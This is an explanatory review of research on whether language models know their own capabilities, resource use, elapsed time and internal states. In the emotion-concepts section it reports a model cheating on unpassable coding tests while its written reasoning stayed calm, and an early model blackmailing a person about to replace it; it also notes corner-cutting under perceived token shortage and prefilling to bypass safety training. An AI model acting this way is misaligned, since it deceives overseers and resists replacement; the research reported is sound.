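*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) is the most thorough study of forecasts and decisions together. The researchers began with 1,140 Python programming tasks. They asked each model how likely it was to solve a task in one attempt, warning that a later failure would have severe consequences, and separately had the model try the task. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task before making its forecast.

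Every Llama, GPT and Claude model tested overestimated its success rate, although most ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at forecasting their success than weaker ones, but more capable Claude models were less overconfident and better at distinguishing the tasks they would complete from those they would fail.

In their second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model a series of nine contracts. A model that accepted a contract had to write the program, earning $1 if it worked and losing $1 if it didn't. Earlier contracts and results stayed in the context window, so the model could learn from them. The models could solve half the tasks, and the 512 series covered every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would earn nothing on average,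 while one that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered.

Some models learned from failure, notably Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the time, which was the ideal rate, and its profits had risen. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as often as before and made almost nothing. Larger and newer models didn't always learn better, since Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

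The successful models had mostly become more selective, not better at telling which tasks they could do. As an invented example, suppose a model accepts 97% of the tasks it can do and 80% of those it can't, and earns 8.5 cents per contract. If it required a higher forecast of success before accepting, it might take 70% of the tasks it can do and 30% of those it can't, and earn 20 cents, without getting any better at telling them apart. A model that couldn't tell them apart at all would gain nothing by being selective, so the weak signal that most models have is worth money once they set the threshold correctly.

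### Were the decisions rational?

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their forecasts, and that inflated forecasts were what cost them money. Their reasoning starts from the forecast *p* at which a model is indifferent between accepting and declining. If *u*(*w*) is the value the model places on having earned *w* dollars so far, then at that point

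*p* × *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) × *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*)

A model that maximizes average profit should accept any contract with a forecast chance of success above 50%. If it accepts only those above 80%, it weights a lost dollar four times as heavily as a gained one. For each level of earnings, Barkan and colleagues found the threshold that best fit a model's choices, and these thresholds correctly predicted nearly all of the choices. They implied that every model was risk-averse.

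This is a fairly lenient test of rationality. Barkan and colleagues also checked that *u* always rises with earnings, but the equation guarantees this whenever the threshold lies between 0 and 1. A threshold also fits very well if a model accepts almost everything. The models wrote each forecast just before the decision, on the same line, so they may have based the decision on the written forecast.

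After several failures, Sonnet 3.5 declined many more contracts but lowered its stated forecasts only a little. This could be risk aversion, but its decisions could also have reflected lower chances of success than it stated. The data fit both explanations. If the second is right, the model's decisions would reflect better self-knowledge than its reports, much as people regulate their heart rate without being able to report it.

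### Forecasts during a long task

An agent halfway through fixing a software problem should be better able to predict whether it will succeed than it was at the start, because it has more information. Barkan and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, using ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls, such as running a command, and estimated its chance of success after each one.

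All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence first rose quickly on tasks they would eventually complete, which made them better at telling successes from failures. It then rose gradually on the tasks they would fail too, and they ended up worse at telling the two apart than when they started. Most OpenAI models got slightly better at telling successes from failures. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the group, became much less overconfident. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than the others.

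In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models on 100 harder software tasks. A separate agent, built on the same model as the agent doing the work, made the forecasts. Before the work began, this forecaster could read the code but not run it. During the work, it saw the record up to the 25%, 50% and 75% points. Afterwards, it reviewed the finished code change, either in the ordinary way or with instructions to search for bugs first.

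| Model | Actual success | Forecast before | Forecast after | Forecast after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

For all three models, forecasts made before the work distinguished successes from failures slightly better than ordinary reviews of the finished work did. In one case, the forecaster gave a task a 45% chance of success because the agent would need to know an obscure setting in the Chromium browser. The reviewer raised this to 82% after seeing plausible code, but the code was wrong. However, 100 tasks are too few to establish the pattern. GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.62 before the work and 0.58 after it, with 95% confidence intervals of 0.50 to 0.75 and 0.46 to 0.70. The difference could easily be chance, and so could most of the advantage over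 guessing.

The forecasters became less confident during the work, but about equally in runs that succeeded and runs that failed. The average forecast for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% three-quarters of the way through, and it fell slightly more on the tasks that succeeded. For all three models, average confidence in successful runs stayed within five percentage points of average confidence in failing runs throughout. A supervisor who stopped a run whenever confidence dropped would therefore have been about as likely to stop a successful run as a failing one.

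Barkan and colleagues found that confidence rose during the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues found that it fell. The studies used different models and tasks, and they also differed in who made the forecast. In Barkan's study, the working agent judged its own progress. Kaddour's study used an outsider who read a partial record, and who may have been less confident simply because the work looked unfinished.

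Asking for bugs helped by lowering every model's forecasts. GPT-5.2-Codex's forecasts fell equally for good and bad work, so an engineer could get a better result by adjusting its ordinary forecasts to match its past record. The other two models' forecasts fell more for bad work, which suggests that the search found real information, although neither difference was statistically significant. The search also raised the cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

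Always forecasting the model's average success rate would have beaten all of these on the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a forecast and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), so lower is better. GPT-5.2-Codex succeeds on 35% of such tasks, and forecasting 35% every time would score about 0.23. The model's own best score was 0.31. A stored fact about the agent would thus have given better probabilities than fresh self-assessment did, though it couldn't help anyone choose between tasks.

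### Newer models

Tests from the second half of 2026 show the same pattern to varying degrees. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 open conjectures in geometry that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. They removed those that were already solved or badly stated, which left 87. The model's forecasts implied that it would settle about 54 of these, but it settled nine, with computer-checked proofs.

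The model proved nine new theorems despite its poor self-assessment. Its forecasts still helped rank the conjectures by how likely it was to settle them (AUROC 0.71). Of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, it settled four (24%), compared with 7% of the rest. With only nine successes, though, the true AUROC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9, and several of the successes came from linked problems solved by the same argument. The model's choice of problems doesn't excuse its overconfidence, because a calibrated forecaster's 60% predictions should be right 60% of the time even on problems it picks itself.

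The gap is smaller on more ordinary work. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their success on computer terminal tasks before acting. GLM-5.2, a frontier model, was overconfident by 13 points on one set of tasks and 15 on a harder set, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident by 38 and 41. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 46 terminal tasks and found that its forecasts were typically about 19 points away from its success rate.

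None of these three studies covers the flagship models of autumn 2026, and no two used the same tasks, so they can't establish a trend. Overconfidence can also shrink without any gain in self-knowledge. A model that always forecasts a 90% chance of success is badly overconfident if it succeeds on 35% of tasks, but perfectly calibrated once it improves enough to succeed on 90%. It would become overconfident again on harder tasks. To show better self-knowledge, a study would have to find that discrimination improved on tasks that are still hard for the model.

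### Its own ability, or difficulty in general?

A forecast of one's own success can be accurate even if it reflects only how hard the task is for everyone. Many of the tests above don't separate knowledge of general difficulty from knowledge of one's own abilities. In the contract experiment, Barkan and colleagues used only tasks that either all or none of the models in their original group had solved, so a perfect judge of general difficulty would have earned the maximum. Yang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b each problem's source and difficulty rating, which must have made success easier to predict.

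One way to separate them is to test whether another model can predict a model's success as well as the model itself can. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trained two large models, one Qwen and one Llama, to predict whether their own and each other's answers were correct. Given only the questions, neither model predicted its own results clearly better than the other model did.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) suspected that such comparisons hide a real difference. The three small models they studied were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions. Someone who could predict one model's results perfectly would therefore be right about another's about 80% of the time, even knowing nothing about that second model. So the researchers trained probes on all the questions but scored them only on those that one model got right and the other got wrong.

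On these factual questions, a probe reading the model's own activations beat the best probe reading another model's activations by about 5%. The advantage was statistically significant for every pair of models, but there was no advantage in maths. This is probably because models have memorised different facts, whereas the same calculations are hard for all of them. The advantage on factual questions is some evidence of privileged access, since the model's activations held information that an observer with the same question lacked. But the amount of information was small, and the probes don't show that the models use it.

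The evidence is even weaker within a single task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an agent trained to forecast its failures. It learned to predict which tasks it would fail, but not which attempts at a task would fail. An agent that has been working on a task for hours needs to predict whether its current attempt will fail, so that it can decide whether to keep going.

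An estimate of a task's general difficulty is enough for an agent to turn down a hopeless one or ask for more time, but it is much less useful for deciding what to delegate to a similar agent. Suppose two models both succeed on the same 60% of tasks, both fail on another 20%, and each is the only one to succeed on another 10%. Each model completes 70% of the tasks working alone. A model that judged general difficulty perfectly could identify the tasks that both or neither could do, but delegating those would gain nothing. To reach 80%, it would have to recognise the 10% of tasks that only the other model can do.

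## Can language-model agents keep track of their time, context and compute?

An agent that can do a task can still run out of tokens, money or time before finishing it. The harness can measure how much of each is left, but how much the remaining work will use depends on what the agent does next, so it has to be forecast. Current models read these measurements almost perfectly when they are given them. They are poor at estimating what is left without the measurements, and poor at forecasting what the remaining work will use even with them.

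### What a model can read and what it must infer

The software that runs a model counts its tokens, and every response reports how many the request used, according to Claude Platform Docs. That report goes to the developer's program, so the model sees it only if the program passes it on. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a beta feature that shows the model a countdown of its remaining tokens. The developer sets the budget for a whole task, including the model's reasoning and the results of its tool calls. The budget is advisory, so the model still has to decide what to drop when tokens run low.

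Time is harder to track because a language model has no clock. If the harness pauses for an hour between two steps, the pause doesn't appear in the text the model reads unless something adds a timestamp.

A model can badly misjudge how full its context window is, even though all the text is in front of it. In *LLM Agents Are Latent Context Managers*, Xu, Li and Zhang (2026) asked four models in the middle of long tasks how many tokens their context held. The median error ranged from 43% for Gemini 3 Flash to 84% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the estimates were almost uncorrelated with the true sizes. The median error fell to zero when the researchers added a dashboard that listed the sizes, but the models then only had to copy a number, so the large errors without it are the more interesting result.

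These errors matter when an agent has to make room in its context. Suppose an agent is 40,000 tokens over its limit, and its context contains one 40,000-token email export that it no longer needs and nineteen 4,000-token notes that it will need later. An agent that knows the sizes moves the export into storage. An agent that picks items at random until it is under the limit will, on average, store about seven notes and later have to fetch them back. Xu and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with less information about sizes has to store more of the material it still needs.

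Real agents showed the same pattern. Of 75 long tasks, Gemini 3 Flash completed 38 with the dashboard and 28 with the same storage tools but no dashboard. With the dashboard, it stored material less often (69 times, compared with 255) and fetched it back more often (105 times, compared with 57).

### Forecasting the cost of unfinished work

Lin and colleagues designed BAGEN to test how well agents forecast the resources they still need to finish a task. They first run an agent without a budget limit and record the resources each step uses. Then, for each step, they show the same model the log up to that point, tell it how much it has used so far, and ask it to either give a range for how much more it will need or declare the task impossible. The model forecasts outside the original run because forecasting also uses tokens.

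A range scores zero if it misses the true value, and otherwise a wider range scores lower. If a task takes another 1,000 tokens, for example, a range of 800 to 1,200 scores 0.6. A range of 400 to 1,600 scores zero, even though it contains the true value, because its width of 1,200 is greater than that value.

Lin and colleagues tested five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that need several searches, real software problems, and a simulated warehouse where the agent manages money, time and storage space. In all twenty combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them. Within a setting, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. The best result came from Gemini 3.1 Pro in the warehouse, where its predicted ranges contained the true amount about half the time.

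The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. They changed their forecasts sharply only in the last fifth of the run, too late to save much of the budget.

Simple extrapolation can make a forecast partly right. An agent that has spent $600 in the first six of 12 turns can guess that it will spend another $600. In the warehouse, the models' forecasts of storage use were mostly more accurate than extrapolation, especially early on, but their forecasts of cost often weren't. The models therefore seem to have some information about how their work will develop, but only for some resources.

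Agents that were good at the tasks weren't reliably good at forecasting the cost. Lin and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.35 between success rates and forecasting quality, which would mean that one explains about 12% of the variation in the other. The figure is rough because the paper describes forecasting quality as the accuracy of the ranges in one place and as judgements of feasibility in another. Individual results show the same pattern. Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly (76%), but its ranges contained the true cost only 23% of the time, compared with 37% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

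This suggests that an agent can be competent without having a good idea of its own resource use. But the agents had no budget limit, so they gained nothing by knowing how much they used. Nayebi's theorems wouldn't lead us to expect such knowledge unless the tasks tested it.

### Training and early stopping

Lin and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to make these forecasts for the box puzzle. Training on examples raised its accuracy at judging feasibility from 25.5% to about 90%. They think the model already had most of this ability and mainly needed to learn the right form of answer.

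The model's predicted ranges improved less. After further training with reinforcement learning, they contained the true resource use 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed because the model called every task impossible or gave invalid answers. Trained forecasters kept only 17–36% of their score on a different task. This suggests that they had mostly learned how many resources one kind of task takes, rather than a general way to predict their own resource use.

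The five larger models' forecasts were useful for deciding when to stop a run, even without being trained to forecast. Stopping each run the first time the model predicts that success is impossible would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

The rule achieves these savings even though models recognise failure late, because it stops a run at the first "impossible", even if the model would have changed its answer at the next step. It also missed many failures, stopping 124 of GPT-5.2 Instant's 215 failed runs and only 62 of Claude Opus 4.7's 169.

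Losing a few successes to save compute can be worthwhile if other work is waiting. Suppose 100 runs each use the same amount of compute and 60 succeed. If the rule halves the compute used by the 40 failures and loses three successes, the agent gets 57 successes with the compute of 80 full runs. At that rate, the original amount of compute would produce about 71 successes.

### How long will this take?

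*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a study from August 2026, asked coding agents to predict how long they would take on 235 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from exam questions to projects lasting hours. A timer outside the agent's computing environment recorded the actual times. Claude Fable 5, in Anthropic's Claude Code harness, overestimated its time about threefold, and GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's Codex harness, about sevenfold. Errors were worst on short tasks, and some forecasts for tasks of several hours were about right.

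The models seem to start from a typical figure and adjust it too little. In an earlier experiment, agents had to rebuild programs without seeing the original code. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted 99 minutes on average and took 85, while GPT-5.5 predicted 72 and took 17.5. Both models' forecasts varied little between programs. When one run took ten times as long as another, Opus 4.8's forecast was typically only about 1.7 times as long, and GPT-5.5's about 1.5 times. Opus 4.8's forecasts were much closer on average because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual guess.

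GPT-5.6 Sol took about 2.5 times as many turns in the Claude Code harness as in Codex, but the models' forecasts didn't change when the researchers swapped harnesses. More information about the task didn't make the forecasts better calibrated either.

When the researchers asked how long a human expert would take, the models gave times three to four times longer than their forecasts for themselves, so those forecasts weren't simply guesses about how long a person would take. The models also predicted that they would be slightly faster than "a frontier AI agent", although they were frontier AI agents themselves.

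### Remembering how long it took

The study then asked agents how long they had worked, and removed their sources of evidence one at a time. With a clock, they were right almost every time. Without the clock, but with everything else in the session, they were off by only a few per cent. Their estimates became much worse when they had only a reconstructed transcript, and the error doubled when the transcript also lacked timestamps. Many agents had been searching their own transcripts for clues such as the dates on files.

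Without timestamps, agents could still tell which of their runs had taken longer. But transcript length had a correlation of 0.91 with the true time, so an outside observer could rank the runs very well by counting words. In live sessions, the agents' estimates still had a correlation of 0.4 with the true time after the researchers controlled for transcript length. Those sessions contained many clues about time, so this result doesn't show that the models have an internal clock.

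The length of a wait is especially hard to judge because waiting produces no text. The study examined AI Village, a project in which several models work together on computers, and found 6,070 pauses where a model chose to stay idle. The typical gap between estimated and actual time more than doubled in these cases. Agents also copied one another's mistakes. One claimed to have worked for "80+ minutes" when 74 had passed, a second confirmed the figure within 25 seconds, and a third adopted it.

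The agents also scored the quality of their finished programs. GPT-5.6 Sol overrated itself by 7 points out of 100, while Claude Opus 5 underrated itself by 11 to 15, the only model in the study to do so. Opus 5's true scores averaged about 97 and Sol's 82, so both models were giving themselves scores in the 80s on average. A fixed habit of giving such scores could explain the difference without any difference in self-knowledge. On one very hard program, both guessed around 70 when their true scores were 7 and 14.5.

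### Too few tokens and too many minutes

Agents overestimated in the runtime study and underestimated in BAGEN, but both results can be right because they concern different quantities. The runtime study asked agents, before they started a task, how many minutes all of it would take. BAGEN asked them to estimate the remaining tokens, or the remaining money, time and storage in a simulated warehouse, usually after work had begun.

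*Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* reports that models tend to underestimate their own speed. A model that does this can overestimate how long a task will take even if it underestimates how many tokens the task needs. Suppose a task takes 60,000 tokens and the model produces 100 tokens a second, so it finishes in ten minutes. If the model expects to need only 40,000 tokens but thinks it produces 22 a second, it will predict about 30 minutes, three times the actual time.

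This explanation is plausible but untested, since neither study collected both forecasts for the same runs. The studies also used different models and tasks. The prompt in *TokenCast* (2026), a study of token forecasting, tells the model not to confuse elapsed time with token counts. To compare the two biases, researchers will need to ask for both figures separately.

An agent that underestimates how many tokens it will use will start jobs it doesn't have enough tokens to finish, while one that overestimates how long it will take may turn down jobs it could have finished before the deadline.

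### When a model thinks it is running out of room

In 2025, the AI company Cognition found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 began to summarise its work and make quicker decisions as it neared the end of its context window (Nolan, 2025, *'I think you're testing me'*). Sometimes it cut corners or left a task unfinished even though it had plenty of space left. Its estimates of its remaining tokens were very precise but consistently too low. Cognition called this behaviour "context anxiety", though the label needn't imply any feeling.

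It is unclear why the estimates were wrong, since Claude Platform Docs say that this model receives a running token count as text. Cognition fixed the problem by enabling a one-million-token window but capping the model's use at 200,000 tokens. The model then worked normally. This is like giving the delivery robot a battery five times larger and still recharging it every 40 km. The charge never gets low enough to make the robot turn back early, and the operator enforces the 40 km limit.

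A wrong estimate of this kind can be worse than none. Suppose an agent has 95,000 tokens left for each of ten jobs, which need 10,000, 20,000 and so on up to 100,000. An agent that ignores its budget completes nine. An agent that estimates it has only 55,000 left will rush the five longest jobs, and if four of those go wrong as a result, it completes six. An agent with a correct estimate completes nine and can ask for more tokens for the tenth. But if most of the jobs had needed more than 95,000 tokens, the agent that ignored its budget would have done badly too.

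Anthropic's engineers had the same trouble with Sonnet 4.5 in their own harness for long coding tasks. When they summarised the earlier conversation to free up space, the model could still end its work too soon, so they had to clear the context window and start a fresh agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped behaving this way, and Anthropic later wrote that the resets "had become dead weight".

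### Testing context anxiety

Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context*, looked for the same behaviour in six models using the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs one at a time. Solving it with *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 4,095 for 12 disks. All the puzzles fitted within the models' token limits. A panel of other language models read the reasoning and flagged attempts that included a claim that the task needed more tokens than the model had available.

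All six models did this at times. It accounted for 73% of Claude Sonnet 3.7's failures and 66% of DeepSeek R1's, but only 11% of Sonnet 4.5's, even though the problem was named for Sonnet 4.5's behaviour.

After each attempt, the researchers asked the model how many tokens the solution had taken. The models overestimated by 24% in flagged attempts and underestimated by 19% in the others. Flagged attempts were 15.3 percentage points less likely to be correct, after controlling for the model and the number of disks. Correct answers were 54% longer if the model had expressed this worry.

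These figures don't establish that bad estimates cause failure. The models gave their estimates after the attempt, so an attempt that was going badly could have produced both a pessimistic estimate and a wrong answer. The two groups' errors also differed in direction but little in size, and a model that underestimates a job will at least attempt it.

Igbinedion and colleagues also tried to train the behaviour away. They took correct solutions to puzzles with even numbers of disks, removed any whose reasoning included the worry, and trained GPT-OSS-20B on the rest. For comparison, they trained another copy on unfiltered correct solutions. They tested both on odd numbers of disks and on a different task, finding the shortest path through a grid.

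| Task | Before training | Trained on solutions without the worry | Trained on all correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 disks | 96.7% | 96.7% | 93.3% |
| 5 disks | 76.7% | 83.3% | 46.7% |
| 7 disks | 3.3% | 6.7% | 0% |
| 5 × 5 grid | 3.3% | 30.0% | 23.3% |
| 7 × 7 grid | 0% | 6.7% | 0% |

The filtering mattered for the disks, since training on all correct solutions made the model worse. On the smaller grid, most of the gain appeared without filtering.

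Training changed the model's behaviour much more than its accuracy. At seven disks, the share of attempts in which it expressed the worry fell from 63% to 34%, but it solved only two of 30 puzzles instead of one. So the untrained model was wrong to think it lacked the tokens but usually right that it wouldn't succeed. After training, it wrote up to 38,000 tokens before giving a wrong answer. An agent that stops expressing this worry may instead acquire the habit that Lin and colleagues found, of spending more and more on a task it can't do.

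### A representation of desperation

A shortage of tokens can also show up in a model's internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters who felt each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a characteristic pattern for each emotion, such as "desperate" or "calm". They could then measure each pattern in other situations, or add it to the model's activity to see what the model did.

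In one long coding session, the model wrote that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. At that point, the "desperate" pattern grew stronger and the "happy" pattern weakened.

To test whether such patterns affect behaviour, the researchers gave the model seven programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass. The model cheated about 5% of the time when they suppressed the "desperate" pattern and about 70% of the time when they strengthened it. Cheating fell from about 65% to 10% as they strengthened the "calm" pattern. In another test, an early version of the model had the chance to blackmail someone who was about to replace it. It did so in 22% of runs normally and in 72% when they strengthened the "desperate" pattern.

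These experiments show that the pattern can change what the model does, but none varied a token budget. The coding session is only one example, and the pattern may have accompanied the decision to be efficient without causing it. Nicole Rust's essay in The Transmitter, *What can AI teach us about ‘emotions’?*, treats the session as a case of the pattern guiding the model towards a good outcome, which goes further than the evidence.

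### Is it like hunger?

The "desperate" pattern partly resembles a bodily need signal. It rose when a resource was running low, and such patterns can alter behaviour across many tasks. Its response to words on a page doesn't rule out the comparison, because a mouse's hunger neurons also respond to cues, such as food the mouse hasn't yet eaten.

But the same food affected those neurons differently in fed and fasted mice, so their response depended on the state of the body as well as the cue. Nobody has shown that a model's "desperate" pattern depends on any information about tokens besides the figure the model reads. Researchers could test this by giving a model a false token count. If the pattern changed with the false count rather than the true one, it would be a response to text. It could still be useful when the count was right, much as a glucose monitor's alarm is useful to someone who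 can't feel low blood sugar.

Hunger also lasts until the animal eats, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns mostly follow whatever emotion is relevant to the passage the model is reading or writing, including other people's emotions. For instance, the "desperate" pattern rose when the model read a frantic email from a company executive. They looked for a pattern that continuously tracked the model's own state and found no convincing one. A model can still draw on earlier parts of its text, so it may be able to keep track of such a state without keeping a pattern constantly active.

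The "desperate" pattern is also much less specific than a need signal. Hunger makes an animal look for food, and thirst makes it look for water. "Desperate" grows stronger when software tests fail, when the model is threatened with replacement and when its token budget shrinks, and it can lead to cheating or blackmail. Models probably learn this association from human writing, in which people under pressure often do drastic things. Sofroniew and colleagues point out that, by the same reasoning, models presumably also represent hunger and fatigue, although they have no stomach or muscles to sense.

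So far, the evidence fits a general response to pressure described in text better than a mechanism that tracks tokens. It also does not show that the model predicts when its tokens will run out.

A supervisor who reads only the model's written reasoning may miss this response. Anthropic's research summary *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes cases in which strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model cheat more while its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical.

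## Can language models observe their own internal processing?

A model that could observe its own processing might notice a pattern such as "desperate" before it affected the work. Asking the model about its internal processing is a poor test of this ability because a model, like a person, can give a convincing answer without observing anything.

### Explanations that only sound right

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and almost everyone denied that it could have influenced them. In another experiment, students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean–moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning "ocean–moon"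 made them more likely to answer "Tide", but they explained their answer by saying that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it.

Psychologists call it confabulation when someone sincerely gives a made-up explanation. Nisbett and Wilson found that outsiders who had only heard about a situation often guessed the same causes that participants reported. The participants therefore seemed to rely on common ideas about why people do things, not on privileged access to their own decisions. Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know other things about themselves directly, such as what they are paying attention to.

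In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comșa and Shanahan (2025) asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. It listed six steps and said it had read the poem aloud several times, which it had no way of doing. This shows that a fluent report is no evidence that the model can introspect, though it doesn't prove that it can't. Language models have learned from vast numbers of human explanations and may be imitating them.

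### What a report would have to be like

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, sets four criteria for an introspective report:

- **Accuracy.** The report is true.
- **Grounding.** The report depends causally on the state it describes, so a different state would have led to a different report.
- **Internality.** The state influences the report inside the model, not through text that the model has already written and can read back.
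- **Metacognitive representation.** The model represents the state as a state of its own, instead of being pushed straight into saying a word.

A model that says it is a language model is accurate, but it may only be repeating what it learned in training, in which case the report isn't grounded. When a model works out its own sampling temperature from the style of a sentence it has just written, the report is grounded but not internal. Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection in a "lightweight" sense, which requires only an accurate report and a causal link between the state and the report.

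The fourth criterion is the hardest to test. If a researcher stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, the model may begin "I am thinking about" and finish with "love" simply because that has become the most likely next word. Lindsey concedes that his experiments provide only indirect evidence that models meet this criterion.

### Planting a concept

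His main method, concept injection, creates an internal state that the researcher knows about and the text doesn't reveal. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which passes a set of activations to the next. The experiment has four steps:

1. Find a pattern for a concept such as "bread". The researcher records the activations at one layer when the model is about to answer "Tell me about bread", then subtracts the average for the same request about other words.
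2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. On those trials, add the pattern to the activations at that layer, at a chosen strength, while the model reads the question and answers. The text of the question stays the same.
4. Ask whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about.

Adding the bread pattern makes a model more likely to say "bread" in any context, so naming the concept is weak evidence that it detected the injection. But the pattern has no obvious connection with the word "yes", so Lindsey counted a trial as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly.

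Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. They gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. The injected patterns also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" to unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no". But the model needed to be told what to look for, which usually doesn't happen when an agent is in the middle of a job. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two out of 50 trials suggested introspection.

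A detector with these error rates would be of limited use to an agent. If half of all trials contain an injection, a "no" from the model lowers the probability of an injection only from 50% to 44%. A "yes" is much more informative, but its reliability depends on the false-alarm rate, and zero false alarms in 100 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Suppose the rate is 3% and a real disturbance affects one step in 100. Over 10,000 steps, the model would catch 20 of the 100 disturbances and raise 297 false alarms, so only about 6% of its alarms would be correct.

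### Disowning a word

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to something an agent might need to do. Developers can write part of a model's reply themselves, which is called prefilling, and people sometimes use this to get around a model's safety training. Lindsey showed the model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and prefilled the reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally replied that it was an accident.

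When he added the bread pattern to the model's activations while it read the original sentence, the model accepted the word as its own more often, and sometimes made up a reason for having thought of it. Injecting a different concept, or injecting "bread" after the forced reply, did not have the same effect. The model's judgement therefore depended partly on its earlier activations, which hold information about what it was going to say. Since nobody had told the model about injected thoughts, this is better evidence of practical self-monitoring than the main experiment, although he still asked the model about its intentions.

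The injection worked best slightly past the middle of the network, whereas in the main experiment it worked best about two-thirds of the way through. Lindsey concludes that a model probably has several narrow mechanisms for monitoring itself rather than one general ability.

### Thinking about aquariums on request

Lindsey also tested whether models can deliberately control their activations. He asked them to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". In every model, the activations resembled the pattern for that word more closely when the model was told to think about it. Most models still showed some of the pattern when told not to. In Opus 4.1, the pattern faded by the last layer, so it had essentially no effect on what the model wrote.

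But the instruction names the word, so the model could succeed just by reading it. Lindsey accepts that this kind of control may not need introspection. *In-Context Neurofeedback* describes a stricter test, designed in response to a similar experiment by Ji-An and colleagues. A model had to repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, it received a score computed from its activations, such as how positive a classifier rated them. The model was told only that it should raise the score, so it would have had to find by trial and error which internal changes helped.

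Four open models showed no reliable control over their internal representations when guided by a score. On neutral sentences, the measured positivity drifted upwards whether the score rewarded positivity, rewarded negativity or was random. Some combinations of model and dataset produced statistically significant effects, but these were small and inconsistent. Models can strengthen a representation that an instruction names, but there is little evidence that they can find and adjust one using feedback alone.

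### Does a model know itself better than others know it?

Researchers can test for privileged access without altering a model's activations by comparing the model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) includes this comparison in its definition of introspection, under which a model introspects only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than a third party could with the same amount of computation or less.

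Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found in *Looking Inward* that a model can predict its own behaviour better than another model trained on the same facts. They trained Llama 3.1 70B to answer questions about what it would do, such as "What would be the second character of your output?", and then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama. On new sets of prompts, Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's 31.8% of the time, despite being the stronger model. When the two models predicted GPT-4o's behaviour instead, GPT-4o was correct 49.4% of the time and Llama 36.6%. With more examples of Llama's behaviour, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

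In a further test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on another model's answers, with no questions about itself in the training data. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests it wasn't just recalling stored facts. They think the model may simulate its answer internally and then identify the property it was asked about.

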